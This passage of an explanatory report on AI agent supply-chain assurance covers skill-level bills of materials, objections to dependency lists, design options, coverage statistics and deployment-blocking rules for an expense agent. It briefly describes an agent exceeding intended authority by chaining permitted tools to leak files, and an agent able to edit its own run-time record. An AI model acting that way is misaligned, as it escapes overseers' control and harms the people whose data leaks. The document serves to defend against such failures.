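Suppose the company has installed three skills. The Skill-BOM for the Oslo claim might show that the agent's software *exposed* the names and descriptions of two of them to the main model and *excluded* the third because company policy forbids using it for foreign bills. It would then show that the model *selected* the hotel-bill skill and that the software *activated* it by loading its full instructions. Each entry would include the skill's source and version, any permission decisions, and links to any other skills it loaded.

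A skill that was exposed to the model but not selected also belongs in the record, since its description was in the model's input and could have affected the result.

According to *Harnessing Agent Skills*, the software can write the record during the run, or somebody can reconstruct it later from logs. Reconstruction needs no new file, but it fails if the logs don't use the same identifiers for runs and skills. Both methods take work, and the paper warns that incomplete records "can create false assurance".

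The complete Skill-BOM is still a proposal. The researchers compared eight existing agent systems with their recommended architecture and gave 15 ratings of "partial" or "unestablished". Fourteen of these were for evidence and feedback, the part that includes records like the Skill-BOM.

Even a complete record would not explain the outcome, because it could show that the model had loaded the instructions for hotel bills but not that it had followed them. The record also covers only skills, not models, tool descriptions or retrieved passages.

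### Objections and replies

Kovrr's *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) argues that because agents pick tools from registries while running, the real set of dependencies is "not knowable when the manifest is generated". Friedman and Leiserson partly agree, noting that some agents exist only for the length of one task.

Kovrr, which sells software for tracking AI components, suggests limiting which registries and capabilities an agent may use. This largely answers the objection for a confined agent, like the one that handles expenses, but much less so for an agent that may install anything from an approved registry. If that registry is npm, for example, the agent could install react-codeshift, which nobody will have listed.

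**Lists go out of date.** Kovrr points out that editing an agent's standing instructions can change its behaviour without triggering a software build or a new component list. Both agent BOM proposals therefore include a hash of the instructions. Dutta and Moharir wrote a program that compares two versions of a BOM. They made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and the program identified all of them. But they edited the BOMs directly, so the test shows that software can compare two lists, which is fairly easy, and not that a list will keep up with the agent. To keep the list current, the agent's software has to update it whenever it loads something.

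**Lists cost too much, especially for small developers.** If customers all demand different lists, as Friedman and Leiserson fear, a small firm would probably suffer most because it has fewer sales to spread the work over. The volunteer who maintains the free email server has no sales and might give up.

Much of the work would be in collecting the information, not in processing it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that worked out compatible versions for graphs of 1,000 components in a median of 27 milliseconds. Getting an answer from a supplier takes much longer. A rule could reduce the burden on small developers by requiring one standard format and putting the duty on the company that deploys the agent. That company runs the email server, so it can list the server's packages itself, but it would still need the currency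 firm's help.

**Lists reveal secrets and help attackers.** Many large model developers regard their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would let them mark it as a "known unknown". Dutta and Moharir also allow "unknown" as an entry, because they think a format that required companies to disclose full prompts or passwords would fail in practice. A hash of the prompt lets an assessor detect a change without reading it.

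Publishing a dependency list would help some attackers more than others. Whoever poisoned LiteLLM didn't need a list of its users, because the users downloaded the malware themselves. But Alex Birsan's dependency confusion tests relied on finding the names of companies' internal packages, and a published component list could have given him those names. This is a good reason to share lists only with people who need them. Even then, an assessor who holds hundreds of companies' lists becomes an attractive target.

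**Requirements reward paperwork.** Vought made this objection when he withdrew the federal attestation rule, and it also applies to component lists. Friedman and Leiserson consider it an advantage that a buyer can easily check whether a list exists and has the right format, but an official with 500 applications to review will be tempted to check only those two things.

The best reply to this objection is to require a different check, in which an assessor runs the agent and compares what it loads with the list. This costs more, so a regulator might do it only for the most powerful agents and a random sample of others. For the remaining agents, legal penalties could help deter false statements. This may be the hardest of the five objections to answer, because the reply depends on assessors doing the work year after year.

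### Four designs

A requirement could take several forms, and some suit certain agents much better than others.

| Design | What the company must have | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fixed graph | Every component, version, hash and link | Agents whose parts the company runs itself | Rented services can change without a new version |
| Closed list | Everything the agent may use, with software that blocks the rest | Agents with a narrow task | Blocks useful components that nobody has approved yet |
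| Selection rule and run-time record | A rule for choosing components and a log of the choices | Agents that search the web or look for new tools | May reveal a bad choice only after the harm |
| Duty scaled to authority | More detail for more powerful agents, filed confidentially with an assessor | A law covering many kinds of agent | Somebody has to judge the agent's authority correctly |

Bhardwaj gives an example of the *complete fixed graph*. His software, SkillFortify, records skills, versions, dependencies and what each skill may access, then produces a lock file and a BOM. It also checks whether a skill can exceed its declared access. His reported scores imply that it found 250 of the 270 malicious skills in his benchmark, and it raised no false alarms. Because it missed the other 20, an installation with a complete graph and a formal analysis can still include a malicious skill.

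A *closed list* of permitted servers doesn't have to predict the agent's choices, but software has to enforce it. If the list is only a document, the expense agent can still connect to a server that isn't on it. The list should also specify versions or hashes.

A *selection rule* could, for example, limit an agent's searches about tourist taxes to official government sites and require a log of every page it reads. An assessor could check the rule before deployment and the log afterwards. The rule would give the agent more freedom than a closed list of pages.

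Scaling the duty to provide a dependency graph to an agent's authority avoids requiring the same work for an agent that drafts replies as for one that moves money. A regulator could start from the autonomy levels and tool tiers that Dutta and Moharir use. Lee and colleagues suggest that a government body or an accredited outside organisation check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence genuine. The same assessor could receive the dependency graph in confidence.

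Authority is hard to measure, though. Chu describes how an agent can go beyond what anyone intended through a series of individually permitted calls. A tool that reads employees' files and one that sends email may each seem to have little authority, but an agent with both can leak the files. A component may also have more access than its purpose suggests, as McMahon's old MCP server did. Any scale of authority should therefore cover the agent's tools in combination and everything each program can reach.

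The designs can also work together. For the expense agent, a closed list with exact versions and a record of each run seems practical. The company would need a fixed graph only for the parts it runs itself and could mark whatever the currency server depends on as unknown.

### When 34 of 40 components are on the list

Suppose the company tests the expense agent and records everything it loads. It observes 40 components: three models, three servers, one skill, one document index and 32 packages. The approved list includes 34 of them, so its coverage is

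34 / 40 = 85%

The six omissions could be acceptable or alarming, depending on what the missing components can access. If all six are packages used by the hotel-bill script, they run in a sealed environment with no network connection or passwords. A fault in one could still produce a wrong total, but the company can test for that with bills whose correct totals it knows.

Now suppose that five of the six missing components are such packages and the sixth is a payroll server that a programmer connected while fixing a bug and forgot to disconnect. The server can change employees' bank details. Coverage is still 85%. Adding the five packages to the list would raise coverage to 97.5%, but the list would still omit the component that could do the most harm. A rule that required 95% coverage would then allow this agent to be deployed and reject the safer one.

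The percentage also leaves out anything the company can't observe. Coverage could reach 100% even though the 40 would not include the firm behind the exchange-rate feed or the model on which the second provider built its receipt reader.

Nor do the 40 include components that the tests never caused the agent to load. Suppose the company removes the payroll server, completes the list and tries another 300 claims, and the agent loads nothing unlisted. If a share p of all claims would make it load something unlisted, the chance that 300 independent tests all miss this is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when

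p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of claims involve an unlisted component. In a year with 10,000 claims, that could still be 100 claims.

This assumes that the test claims are a random sample of real ones and that each is a separate test. Huang found no violations of one rule in 456 runs, but the runs covered 114 tasks, each repeated four times. Counting tasks instead of runs raised the upper limit on the violation rate from about 0.7% to 2.6%. If the company's 300 tests were 75 claims, each repeated four times, its limit would rise from 1.0% to 3.9%.

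Testing the agent on additional ordinary claims may never reveal a component that it loads only in an emergency. The company should create such situations, for example by switching off the receipt-reading model to see whether the agent turns to another one. It should also look for listed components that the agent never loaded in any test. If one of these is a skill for Japanese receipts, the skill counts as declared, but the company has no evidence about how the agent behaves with it.

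### What should block deployment or reopen approval

Since the percentage can mislead, the decision should depend on what each missing or unknown component could do. The expense agent should not go into use if any of the following is true:

- An unlisted component can move money, send data out or read passwords.
- The agent can connect to a server or install a package that isn't on the list.
- The tested versions differ from the ones about to go into use, and nobody has shown that the difference doesn't matter.
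- The agent can edit its own list or run-time record.

An "unknown" entry doesn't have to block deployment if the company can limit the harm the component might cause. The company may not know where the currency firm gets its rates, but it can compare each rate with one from a central bank and send any large difference to a person for review. If nobody can limit the harm from an unknown component, the company should replace it or keep the agent from acting on its results.

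After approval, how much the company has to review depends on which part of the safety case a change affects.

| Change | What is now in doubt | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the main model | Nearly every test result | Repeat all tests and approve the agent again |
| New version of the receipt-reading model | Whether amounts are correct | Repeat the receipt tests, then some complete claims |
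| New server or wider permissions | Limits on payments and on where data go | Approve the agent again before it uses them |
| New wording in a tool description | How the main model uses all its tools | Have a person read it, then test it with the current model |
| Package update inside the sealed script | The script's arithmetic | Run the script's tests automatically |
| Payment limit raised from €500 to €5,000 | Whether the old error rate is still acceptable | Approve the agent again |

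The last change does not alter the dependency graph. A company that reopened approval only when the graph changed would miss it, and would let the agent pay ten times as much even though it had been tested only for small claims.
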